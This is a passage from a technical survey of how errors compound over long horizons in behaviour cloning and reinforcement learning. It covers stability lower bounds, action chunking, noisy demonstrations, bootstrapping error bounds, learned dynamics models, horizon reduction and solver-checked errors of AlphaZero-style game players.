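A system is called stable if the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast. The theorem assumes that the system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The dynamics and the expert are deterministic and smooth, so small changes in the state or action have small, gradual effects. The learner is given n expert runs but not the dynamics, and it cannot try out actions.

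The theorem covers every learning method that returns a "simple" policy. A policy is simple if it uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. A standard smooth neural network qualifies, with or without fixed Gaussian noise on its output. The same limit applies to methods that are given the reward or try to infer the expert's goal, unless they interact with the system.

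For any such method, the theorem's family of tasks includes one where the expected value loss is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the training error a good learner can achieve on the expert's states. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 at 50 steps, 132 at 100 and 17,000 at 200. If the training error falls as 1/n, the learner needs twice as many expert runs for every 14 extra steps to keep this bound constant. The bound stops growing at a cap, which is lower for policies that can change more sharply from one state to the next.

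The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that look identical in the recordings. The core of the construction is a state with two coordinates. The recordings show how the experts respond along the second coordinate, where they act alike, but not how either responds to a deviation along the first.

Suppose the learner copies the visible behaviour and responds to a deviation x along the first coordinate with the action kx. For one setting of the construction, the next deviation is (1.25 + k)x in system A and (−0.94 + k)x in system B. Expert A uses k = −1.25 and expert B uses k = 0.94, so each removes the deviation in one step in its own system but would more than double its size in the other. The best compromise, k ≈ −0.16, multiplies the deviation's size by about 1.09 per step in both systems, so after 50 steps it is roughly 88 times its original size.

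System A is stable when left alone, even though 1.25 is greater than 1, because its second coordinate pulls the first one back. The expert's visible actions cancel this pull, so a learner that copies them removes what keeps the system stable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would depart from the expert's visible actions, which also lowers reward.

The learner must still make an initial error for the system to magnify. Half of the runs therefore start in a separate region, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate. The resulting error pushes the learner away from the resting point along the first coordinate, while the expert lands exactly on that point and stays there. Like the recordings of ALVINN's human driver, the expert's runs contain no recoveries. A learner that knew the dynamics could avoid this growth in error by considering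 only policies that stabilise them.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version with a milder setting. They trained policies on 8,192 expert runs and tested them from 80 starting states on runs of 2 to 32 steps. In the linear part of this system, a policy that did not respond along the unseen coordinate would multiply a deviation by 1.125 per step, or about 43-fold over 32 steps. Errors compounded badly under ordinary cloning with square-error loss. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse in actual runs. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but because those errors did not accumulate, random actions outperformed the learned policies in the end.

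This is a worst case in a purpose-built family of systems, so it does not show how common the problem is. If the dynamics can be unstable without feedback, the worst case is harsher, and the bound grows as 2^H, about a thousandfold in ten steps, until it reaches a cap. This bound applies to any learner that has only the expert's runs, whatever kind of policy it returns, but the proof requires a state with many dimensions, about 43 for runs of 100 steps.

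### Nearly identical policies with very different rewards

Small details of training can also determine whether a cloned policy works over a long run. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned an expert for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, from 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps. They made the problem as easy as they could, with deterministic dynamics, a deterministic expert, plenty of data and a network that could represent the expert. The policy's reward still swung sharply between consecutive training updates, while its loss on held-out expert actions changed smoothly.

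They traced the swings to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way of training neural networks. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the network's weights move partly at random. These movements barely change any single predicted action, but feedback between policy and body can magnify the changes over 1,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the weights of a good policy, the reward jumped erratically, while the error in predicted actions changed almost linearly.

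Block and colleagues tried 278 changes to the training set-up. Larger networks, different designs and standard regularisation, which discourages overfitting, did not stop the swings. Using fresh expert runs at every update did not stop them either, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped but made training much slower. Keeping a running average of the weights over successive updates worked well and added almost no computation.

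The expert controls the same body without trouble, so the instability comes from combining the body with an imperfect policy. These results are compatible with Foster and colleagues' later finding that loss on Walker2d did not grow with H, because average loss can stay flat while individual versions of a policy vary widely. But the results mean that error on the expert's states is a poor guide to which version to deploy.

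### Committing to several actions at once

A policy whose reactions make its errors worse may do better by reacting less often. In *action chunking*, the policy plans several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between.

Suppose each new plan enlarges the current deviation by 50%, and the system on its own shrinks it by 10% per step. A policy that replans at every step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, each time. A policy that replans every eight steps multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.65, per chunk. In this example, four steps is the shortest chunk that makes the deviation shrink.

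Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They assume that the system is stable without feedback and that the learner's plans come from a policy that would stabilise some internal model of the system, even an inaccurate one. With long enough chunks, the squared distance from the expert's run, capped at 1 per step and summed over all steps, is then at most a constant times the training error, regardless of H. The necessary chunk length depends only logarithmically on how sensitive the system and the policy are. The policy must execute the chunk before replanning, so predicting 16 actions and replanning after the first does not give this guarantee.

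They tested this on a simulated robot arm that has to hang up a tool, which requires precise insertion. When the policy was trained on 100 expert runs, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate over replanning at every step, and the number of predicted actions mattered much less. Zhang and colleagues point out that such arms typically follow position commands through a low-level controller, which makes them stable without feedback from the policy. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that is unstable without feedback, chunking was disastrous.

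*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested more directly whether robot systems shrink small errors, using 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action and tracked the deviation for 24 steps while the robot replayed the rest of its recorded actions. A state counted as stable if the deviation clearly shrank by at least half, and as unstable if it clearly at least doubled. In each dataset, at most 5.5% of states were stable, between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest showed no clear change of that size. Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped the growth but rarely reversed it.

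Deviations typically widened over the first few steps and then levelled off, so the growth did not continue exponentially. When Goyal measured only the first eight steps, between 40% and 85% of states counted as unstable. Extrapolating from those steps with the one-line formula above would greatly exaggerate the deviation later in the run. Goyal varied the length of the measurement, not the task, so these results don't show how value loss grows with H.

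Only 1.4% of the states in Goyal's tool-hanging demonstrations were stable, yet Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped a great deal on that task. The system may still be weakly stable, because Goyal's threshold would exclude states where deviations shrink by only 2% per step. But deviations grew slightly at the median state, which makes it more likely that chunking helps on this task for a reason other than stability.

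*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such reason. Human demonstrators pause and differ in style, so a policy that sees only the current state and chooses again at every step can waver between strategies. Executing a chunk of actions commits the policy to one strategy, but makes it slower to react to anything unexpected.

In a small test of this trade-off, a demonstrator moved from position 0 to position 10 and paused for several steps at position 5. When every move succeeded, policies that executed ten actions at a time reproduced the pauses exactly, and their distance from the demonstrator's action distribution was 0.00. Policies that executed one action at a time had a distance of 4.03. When 40% of moves failed at random, executing one action at a time did better, with a distance of 0.36 against 1.11 for ten. When 20% failed, policies that executed five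 at a time did best.

The same reversal occurred on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The table gives success rates under increasing random noise in the robot's actions.

| Noise level | Executes whole chunks | Replans at every step | Replans with Bidirectional Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| 1.0 | 26.9% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.0% | 29.5% | 31.7% |

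These results show a limit on where chunking is useful, because a robot that commits to a plan cannot respond to a gust of wind or a moving object until the chunk ends. They do not contradict the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues, which assumes deterministic dynamics.

Bidirectional Decoding, the method in the last column, tries to combine commitment to a plan with quick reactions. At every step, it replans by drawing a batch of candidate plans, 16 by default, and choosing one that stays close to the previous plan and resembles the output of a well-trained policy more than that of a poorly trained one. Across seven simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues report a relative improvement of 32% over replanning with a single candidate. Computation time on Push-T roughly doubled. In a test where a real robot arm had to pick up a cup that someone was pulling along on a string, the method succeeded at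 least twice as often as the alternatives over 20 attempts each. With ordinary chunks, the arm often failed even to approach the cup. On Push-T without noise, however, executing whole chunks did better than replanning with Bidirectional Decoding.

### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

Another remedy changes the data: during demonstrations, random noise is added to each of the expert's actions before the robot executes it. The expert then has to correct the resulting deviations, and the recordings include these corrections. Pomerleau's shifted images served the same purpose for ALVINN. In the van example above, noise would push the van off-centre, where a clone that steers back can be told apart from one that steers the wrong way.

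Zhang and colleagues prove that this works even when the system is unstable without feedback, as long as the expert keeps it stable and both the dynamics and the policies are smooth. If half of the expert runs have added noise, the learner's total squared distance from the expert is at most proportional to

H × training error / σ²

where σ is the size of the noise and the training error is an average over both kinds of run. The guarantee holds for noise up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system is. The exponential dependence on H has become linear, and under mild further conditions it disappears once there is enough data. Simchowitz and colleagues had already proved a related linear bound for ordinary cloning when the expert's states are sufficiently spread out.

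The learner also needs runs without noise. Noise pushes the expert off its usual path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs can keep an error that more data will not remove. Recording the action the expert intended, rather than the noisy version, is equally important. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues added noise of about 0.4 to action components that range from −1 to 1. Recording the intended actions improved the cloned policy, but recording the noisy ones was catastrophic.

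Plain random noise is enough because it enters the system through the actions, as the learner's own errors do. The noisy runs therefore explore most in the directions where the system magnifies errors most. This makes repeated rounds of expert advice, as in DAgger, unnecessary under the theorem's conditions. In the HalfCheetah experiments, a single round of noisy demonstrations matched more elaborate methods with repeated rounds. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, DAgger could do worse than plain noise.

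The smoothness condition does not hold everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks. For instance, a person threading a needle by remote control may be unable to finish if the noise keeps shaking the arm.

### Diffusion and other richer policies

A *diffusion policy* generates an action by starting from random numbers and refining them over several rounds. It can produce quite different actions for the same state, so the theorem about simple policies does not cover it. Researchers usually use diffusion policies because human demonstrations vary, but Simchowitz and colleagues argue that these policies can help even when the expert is perfectly consistent.

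The argument uses a system in which the next deviation is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, where x is the current deviation and u is the learner's action, and the learner does not know which. If the policy always plays u = kx, the deviation becomes at least 1.1 times as large at each step in one of the two cases. If the policy instead tosses a coin at each step to choose between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x, half the time it removes the deviation for good, and half the time it makes it 2.2 times as large. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 still has a deviation, but in that run it has grown about 2,700-fold.

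The average deviation still grows as 1.1^t, but a run that has already failed can't get much worse. If each step can lose at most 1 point and the first deviation loses 0.001, the expected loss per step never rises above about 0.002. A policy with memory can do even better here by inferring the sign from the effect of its last action.

These examples do not provide a general guarantee. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of smooth random policies, the loss on their hard systems can fall more slowly with extra data than the training error does. If the dynamics can be unstable without feedback, no kind of policy avoids exponential loss in the worst case. In their simulation, a diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better than ordinary cloning. Predicting chunks of four or eight actions improved it further, and the error no longer grew exponentially.

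Other experiments give less support to the idea that richer policies alone solve the problem. Block and colleagues also trained transformers that took the last 32 states and actions as input, and their rewards fluctuated too. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, diffusion policies that replanned at every step tended to switch between strategies and move jerkily. Choosing randomly helps when the policy doesn't know which correction is right, but it can do harm when the policy keeps switching between two good plans.

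In the six tasks in Goyal's study that used diffusion policies, replanning rarely made a deviation shrink. These policies learned only from ordinary demonstrations, with no added noise and no examples of recovery. Goyal recommends training on disturbed states paired with the right corrections, but did not test whether this makes deviations shrink.

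## Bounds and experiments in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from reward instead of copying an expert. If a policy driving a van loses points whenever the van leaves the road, it can learn by trial and error to steer back, so nobody has to demonstrate recoveries. But errors can still build up in the estimates of future reward that the policy uses to choose its actions.

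### Bootstrapping

The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from following a policy from that state. The simplest way to estimate it is to finish many runs and average the totals, but this takes a lot of data and only gives values for the policy that produced the runs. Most methods instead use temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the estimate for each state towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. Researchers call this *bootstrapping* because it trains one estimate on another. Q-learning does the same for Q values, which estimate the total reward from taking a particular action first.

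Suppose a courier earns 10 points only at the end of a route, but the estimated value of the last junction is 12. Training moves the estimate for the junction before it towards 12, then the one before that, until the error reaches the start of the route. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, attribute the brittleness of Q-learning on long tasks to this backward spread of errors.

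Distribution shift works in the opposite direction, from early steps to later ones, and a policy trained by bootstrapping can suffer from both.

### The classical bound

Value iteration is the easiest version of bootstrapping to analyse. It keeps an estimate for every state and updates them all at once, replacing each with the best available sum of immediate reward and γ times the next state's estimate. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, earning one point at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 points. This total equals 1/(1 − γ), which therefore plays the role of H.

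In approximate value iteration, every update adds some error, for instance because a neural network cannot store the new values exactly. Let ε be the largest error that any update makes in any state. This ε is a number of points, not the probability of a wrong action as in earlier sections. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give the classical bound on the value loss after many iterations:

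2γε / (1 − γ)²

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 198 points. This is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100 points.

One of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) comes from bootstrapping. Each iteration keeps up to 99% of the previous error and adds up to 0.01, so the estimates can end up wrong by 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1 point. The other factor comes from acting on the estimates. A greedy policy picks the action that looks best, and if the estimates are off by 1 point, that action can be up to 1.98 points worse than the best one. As in the performance difference lemma, these losses add up over the run, so they can total 198 points over an effective horizon of 100 steps.

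If the value function were instead given, with an error of at most ε = 0.01 in every state, acting greedily on it would lose at most 2γε/(1 − γ), or 1.98 points. With bootstrapping, the guarantee is a hundred times weaker because ε is the error of one update, and the errors of many updates accumulate.

Scherrer and Lesner use a chain of numbered states to show that the classical bound is tight. In state 1, the agent stays put and receives zero reward. In any other state, it can move down one state for zero reward or stay and receive a negative reward, so moving is always optimal. At iteration k, the update sets the estimate for state k too low by ε and the estimate for state k + 1 too high by ε. Bootstrapping carries earlier errors up the chain, where they add to the new ones. Eventually, staying in one particular state has the same estimated value as moving, and a policy that breaks the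 tie by staying remains there forever.

With ε = 0.01, the penalty for staying once is at most 1.98 points, so this mistake is easy to recover from. The policy loses up to 198 points because it repeats the mistake at every step. The total can exceed 100 because the penalties are larger than one point. With ε = 0.005, every reward fits within a range of one point, and the policy can still lose almost 99 of a possible 100 points.

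Scherrer and Lesner address this by keeping the policies from earlier iterations and cycling through them, using a different one at each step. In the chain, each policy goes wrong in a different state, so if one wrongly keeps the agent in place, the next moves it on. Cycling through the last ten policies reduces the bound from 198 to about 21, and cycling through all of them reduces it to 1.98 in the limit.

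### Early and late training iterations

The classical bound assumes the worst possible error in every iteration. Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos found in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (2010) that errors in later iterations contribute more to the final loss, and that the effect of earlier errors decays exponentially. They also replaced the maximum error over all states with a kind of average, so a large error in a rarely visited state need not make the bound useless.

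*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) gives a simple formula for this decay in approximate policy iteration, a related method that evaluates a whole policy in each round:

accumulated error = error in this iteration + γ × accumulated error from the iteration before

With γ = 0.99, an error made 100 iterations before the end counts 37% as much as one made in the last iteration, and an error made 500 iterations before the end counts less than 1% as much. Early errors therefore matter little if training continues long enough and later iterations are more accurate.

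These iterations are rounds of training, not steps in a run. An error in the last iteration can affect the estimate for any state, whether the policy reaches that state at step 1 or step 1,000.

### Learned models and the simulation lemma

Model-based methods learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a *rollout*, a simulated run in which a policy can be tested without acting in the real world. Model-free methods learn values or policies without such a model.

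The standard result on how prediction errors add up is the simulation lemma, which Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, states as follows:

error in a policy's estimated value ≤ V_max / (1 − γ) × average prediction error

V_max is the largest possible total reward. The prediction error in a state is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each next state. The average is over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the real environment.

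Suppose a model puts 0.1% of its probability on the wrong next states. Over 100 steps, a rollout and a real run have at most about a 10% chance of diverging. If they diverge, the estimate can be wrong by at most V_max, so its average error is at most about 10% of V_max. The lemma's bound is 20% because its measure counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

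For a fixed V_max, this bound is linear in the effective horizon. If every step is worth up to one point, V_max also grows with the horizon, and the bound in points becomes quadratic, like the one for behaviour cloning. Jiang notes that almost all methods that learn from single transitions have at least linear error growth. For finding a good policy, popular model-free methods often have a quadratic bound on the same scale, while model-based methods keep a linear one. In theory, model-based methods therefore do no worse than model-free ones and sometimes do better, but practitioners tend to see compounding error mainly as a problem for learned models.

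### How prediction errors grow in rollouts

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) measured how prediction errors accumulate over long rollouts. A one-step model receives the real state only at the start. Each later prediction starts from the previous one, so it carries that prediction's error and adds its own.

The researchers built artificial systems with three state variables and a setting ρ that determines how quickly disturbances die away, much like the multiplier a for the van. They trained neural networks on 100 runs and tested them on 100 others. When the systems were clearly stable, the prediction error soon levelled off. It grew quickly as ρ approached 1, the border of instability, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot. Lowering ρ further below 0.25 had little effect.

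Raising the random noise in the system from ten to fifteen times its default level also made the prediction error about fifteen times worse. The system itself affected the error more than the model's design did. Lambert and colleagues also tested a simulated cart balancing a pole, a small drone and a robot arm, and the size and shape of the error curves varied widely between systems.

These experiments measure prediction error for fixed sequences of actions, not value loss. A planner can choose well with inaccurate predictions if the predicted ranking of its options is correct. But error levels off in stable systems, which shows that feeding a model its own predictions does not always make error grow exponentially.

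Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps rollouts short to avoid compounding error. An error that grows by 10% per step is only 1.6 times as large after five steps. Lambert and colleagues point out that short rollouts give up much of the benefit of having a model, which is to anticipate the distant future. The learner also needs a value for everything beyond the rollout, and if it uses a bootstrapped estimate, it takes on the errors in that estimate.

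Another response is to predict several steps ahead at once. Lambert and colleagues mention a model that takes how far ahead to predict as an input, which avoids feeding predictions back into the model. At the time, it worked only with controllers that could be written as a formula.

### Why models do worse in practice than in theory

Jiang suspects that the problem with learned models is the one-step error itself, not how it accumulates. The simulation lemma requires a model to give the right probabilities for the next state. Most practical models instead output a single predicted state, and training reduces its distance from the true one. By the lemma's measure, a model that is always off by a millimetre is wrong every time, just as a copied steering angle that is slightly off counts as wrong when angles are scored only as right or wrong.

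A small distance between the predicted and true states is good enough when nearby states have similar values. A one-centimetre error hardly matters to a van in the middle of its lane, but it may determine whether the run succeeds if the van is at the edge of a ditch. Models that predict raw images can also generate images that the real system could never produce. Jiang cites a 2017 study by Talvitie in which this often led to bad error accumulation.

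MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model, trains that model to predict rewards over several steps instead of predicting images. Jiang shows that this training can favour a wrong model when chance is involved. Suppose the first step leads to room A or room C with equal probability. Turning left earns a point in A, and turning right earns a point in C. In a wrong model, the first step always leads to room B, where either turn earns half a point.

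Training runs the recorded actions through each model without the record of which room came up. The correct model picks a room at random, so its predicted reward is off by one point half the time, for an average squared error of 1/2. The wrong model always predicts half a point, for a squared error of 1/4. Training therefore selects the wrong model, which predicts a reward of 1/2 for the best policy even though that policy earns 1.

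Without chance events, the correct model does score best given unlimited data, but the amount of data needed may be enormous. In another of Jiang's examples, a wrong model predicts a reward of 100 for turning right at every step, when the true reward is zero. If the recorded actions are random, only one run in 2^H contains that exact sequence, or about one in a million for H = 20. Predicting many steps at once can thus avoid compounding errors but introduce an error that training almost never detects.

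### A thousand times more data

The bounds do not show how much bootstrapping hurts in practice. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner gets a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out actions. The study tested whether enough data alone makes a hard task solvable, using up to a billion transitions (single steps) per task, compared with about a million in standard datasets.

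The four tasks came from OGBench, a suite of simulated robotics problems. In two of them, a robot arm had to solve the puzzle Lights Out, with 20 buttons in one task and 24 in the other. In the third, the arm had to move eight cubes into place, and in the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a giant maze. Scripted controllers made the recordings by pressing random buttons, moving random cubes and walking to random places. Each recording was 1,000 steps long, or 4,000 in the maze. The learner then had to reach specified goals.

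Park and colleagues tried to remove every difficulty except the length of the tasks. They gave the learner exact positions instead of camera images and excluded some goals that might have required skills absent from the data. On easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved with more data, so the scripted recordings were good enough to learn from.

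On the full tasks, none of the four standard methods solved all four problems, and all failed completely with eight cubes. The table shows success rates on the 20-button puzzle. The first column of results is for SAC+BC, which bootstraps one step at a time and penalises departures from the recorded actions.

| Recorded transitions | SAC+BC, one-step targets | SAC+BC, 25-step targets | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
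| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |

With one-step targets, a thousand times more data did not change the average success rate. That average also combines very uneven results, since with a billion transitions the policy reached one of the puzzle's five goals 79% of the time and never reached the other four.

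A 25-step target adds the next 25 recorded rewards to an estimate for the state that follows. Information about a goal 1,000 steps away then passes through 40 estimates instead of 1,000. The network and the rest of the training objective stayed the same, so the increase from 16% to 71% came from the longer targets. With only a million transitions, the longer targets did worse.

The researchers also tried to improve the one-step method in other ways. They used networks up to 35 times larger, the largest of which had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. They trained for five times as long, and varied the learning rate, batch size and type of network. Some changes helped on individual tasks, particularly the maze, but none worked as well overall as shortening the horizon.

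### The combination lock

Robotics tasks can be hard for many reasons, so Park and colleagues isolated bootstrapping in a simple task whose true values are known. In this task, called a combination lock, there are H states in a row and two actions. The right action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point at every step until the lock opens. A policy that always acts the same way in the same state can only succeed if it chooses the right action in all H states, because a single wrong choice sends the agent back every time.

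One experiment compared one-step Q-learning with a version that used 64-step targets, on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. As the locks got longer, success fell faster for the one-step version. The two versions had similar TD errors, so both matched their own training targets about equally well. But the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and the estimates got worse with distance from the end of the lock.

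Suppose every estimate misses its target by 0.01 points, always in the same direction. The TD error is then 0.01 everywhere, but the estimate at the start of a 4,096-state lock is wrong by about 41 points with one-step targets and about 0.64 with 64-step targets. Someone who monitored only the TD error would not notice this difference. If the misses had random signs, they would partly cancel, and the errors at the start would be about 0.64 and 0.08 points.

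The 64-step version has one advantage in this comparison, because every sequence in its data consists of either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones. A wrong first action is therefore always followed by 63 more wrong ones, which makes it look about 63 points worse than it is and makes the right action easier to identify. This may explain part of the gap in success, but it is less likely to explain the gap in estimation error, which the researchers measured against the number of steps remaining to the goal.

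In the lock, we also expect most wrong actions to come early in a run, for two reasons. First, bootstrapped estimates are least accurate at the start, where the goal is furthest away. Second, a single wrong action loses only one step in the first state, compared with about 4,000 near the end of the longest lock. The two actions therefore have almost the same value at the start, and a small estimation error is enough to reverse their order. As in Scherrer and Lesner's chain, a mistake that loses little when made once can still ruin the run if the policy repeats it forever.

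### Shorter horizons for the policy

Even with accurate values, a policy still has to learn which action suits each state and goal, and this becomes more complicated when the goal is far away. Park and colleagues therefore also split the policy in two. A high-level policy proposes a state to reach about 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a low-level policy chooses the actions to get there.

Their own method, SHARSA, combines this split with multi-step value estimates. The high-level policy proposes 32 intermediate states, and SHARSA picks the one with the highest estimated value. A low-level policy trained by behaviour cloning then chooses the actions. The table compares SHARSA with the other methods on the remaining tasks, all trained on a billion transitions.

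| Task | Plain cloning | One-step SAC+BC | Multi-step SAC+BC | Two-level cloning | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-button puzzle | 0% | 16% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 21% |
| Giant maze | 0% | 5% | 82% | 19% | 48% |

The maze results are from after one million training updates, and the others are averages from near the end of five million.

Longer value targets helped a lot in the maze and also helped with the puzzle, but did not help with the cubes. Two-level cloning, which learns no values, moved the cubes successfully in 27% of attempts. Bootstrapping error therefore cannot be the only reason long tasks are hard. Even SHARSA failed every attempt at one of the five goals in the 24-button puzzle, and no method mastered all four tasks.

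### Newer ways to shorten the horizon

Multi-step targets can introduce errors of their own. If a recorded robot makes a good move and then wastes the next 24 steps, a 25-step target lowers the good move's estimated value because of the delay. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that each poor action within the target adds a systematic bias, which grows towards a limit proportional to H. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) raises the related concern that when the target mixes recorded actions with the learner's later choices, it is unclear which policy's value the estimate describes.

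Short targets therefore accumulate errors from many estimates, while long ones include the mistakes in the recordings. Several methods from 2026 try to avoid this trade-off.

Abraham and colleagues keep one-step targets and use longer stretches of the recordings only as a check. The best possible value of an action is at least the reward a recorded run went on to earn plus the best possible value of the state where that stretch ended. When outcomes involve chance, this holds on average, but a lucky run can exceed the best possible value. Their method penalises estimates that violate such limits. If the recorded robot was slow, the limit is low but does not lower the estimate. The check reuses numbers the network has already computed, so it adds little to the running time.

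*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) introduces a method that chooses both an intermediate state and the number of steps to reach it, picking the combination that is expected to yield the most reward. Across 50 OGBench tasks, it outperformed methods that use a fixed number of steps, with particularly strong results on complex, long tasks.

The method in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* is designed to shorten the chain of estimates without introducing the bias from poor recorded actions. With the same number of training targets, it outperformed one-step learning, fixed multi-step learning and the method of Abraham and colleagues, especially on the hardest long tasks. Each comparison was run by the developers of one of the methods, so the ranking is provisional. But the methods are based on the same diagnosis that Park and colleagues made,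 and their gains over one-step or fixed-length targets support that diagnosis.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) estimates long distances by combining estimates of shorter ones. If each estimate joins two halves, a distance of 4,096 steps needs only 12 levels, but the errors in the two halves still add up. Training on long distances before the short estimates have settled also makes the long estimates depend on ones that are still wrong. In a toy environment, training the short distances first reduced long-range error, and the benefit grew with the horizon. TRL, a recursive method without this ordering, had larger long-range errors than ordinary multi-step learning.

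The toy environment was necessary because nobody has an exact formula for the true values in OGBench, and approximations become less accurate as the horizon grows. This problem does not arise in solved games, where an oracle can check every move of a program such as AlphaZero.

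## Games with known perfect play: at which moves learned players err

In a solved game, a computer can work out the result of any position under perfect play, as reliably at move 3 as at move 30. We can therefore measure how often a learned player errs at each move without relying on human judges or estimated values.

Some wrong moves change the result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw. Others only change how long the game lasts, such as a move that allows checkmate in nine instead of five. If a win is worth one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, only moves that change the result cause value loss. A player cannot recover that loss against a perfect opponent but often does against a fallible one.

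### AlphaZero-style players in Connect Four

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to examine likely continuations. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, give the rule for growing the tree. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

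Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate over the positions examined after that move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. The rule favours moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the search has tried less often. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the share of visits each move received, and its estimate towards the game's result.

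In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained players of this kind on Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a seven-column, six-row grid and try to line up four. The first player can force a win, but only by starting in the centre column. Each training run used 14,000 games of self-play, and they then checked 60 full games from three runs with an exact solver.

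The players matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, but all 60 games contained errors. The first error came at move 0.87 on average, counting the opening move as move 0, so in most games at least one player erred on their first turn. If errors had been equally likely at every move, an error rate of 21.5% would have put the first one at about move 3.7. The errors were also clustered: games lasted 36 moves on average, and the longest stretch without an error averaged 17 moves, compared with about 10 if errors had been evenly scattered.

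The solver gives faster wins and slower losses a better score, and Kong and colleagues count any move below the best score as an error, so some errors do not affect the result. They print one game by the plain version move by move. Three of its eight errors only slowed a win or hastened a loss, while the other five changed the result that perfect play from that point would produce. The first player lost the winning position with the opening move, the game then moved between lost and drawn for that player, and a mistake by the second player finally made it a win again. The first player won, as under perfect play, so the five errors cannot be detected from the final score.

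Seven of the eight errors came in the first 15 moves, partly because late moves are easier to get right. Columns fill up as the game goes on, and the printed moves show which ones were still open. At ten of the last 24 moves, every open column was equally good, so no error was possible. Excluding those ten, the players still erred on 7 of the first 15 moves but only 1 of the other 14. A single game proves little, but this one is consistent with the other 60, in which first errors came early and long stretches had no errors.

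The paper does not state whether the players in those 60 games chose some moves at random, as AlphaZero does in training. Randomness would add errors, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the printed game used no randomness and still began with a losing move.

### Chomp and the size of the board

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid, which removes that square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left square loses. There are no draws, and Kong and colleagues count any winning move as correct, so every error changes the result. They score only moves from winning positions, since every move from a losing position loses.

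After 7,000 games of self-play, the plain version found a winning move 60.9% of the time on a 9 × 10 board and 47.4% on a 10 × 11 board. On both boards, the first move was an error in all 60 games. That 100% error rate is well above the average for the whole game, so the usual bias in counts of first errors does not fully explain the result.

Kong and colleagues report that play became consistently correct only late in the game, when much of the board was gone. In the two games they print, the players made no more errors once 26 of 90 squares remained on the smaller board and 32 of 110 on the larger.

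Another version trained with help from the oracle. It received an extra penalty whenever its network gave low probability to the oracle's moves. The search and the self-play stayed the same.

| | Connect Four | Chomp 9 × 10 | Chomp 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moves, plain version | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| Correct moves, trained with oracle | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Perfect games out of 60, plain version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
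| Perfect games out of 60, trained with oracle | 0 | 34 | 60 |
| Correct in random positions, plain version | 58.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct in random positions, trained with oracle | 76.8% | 100% | 82.9% |

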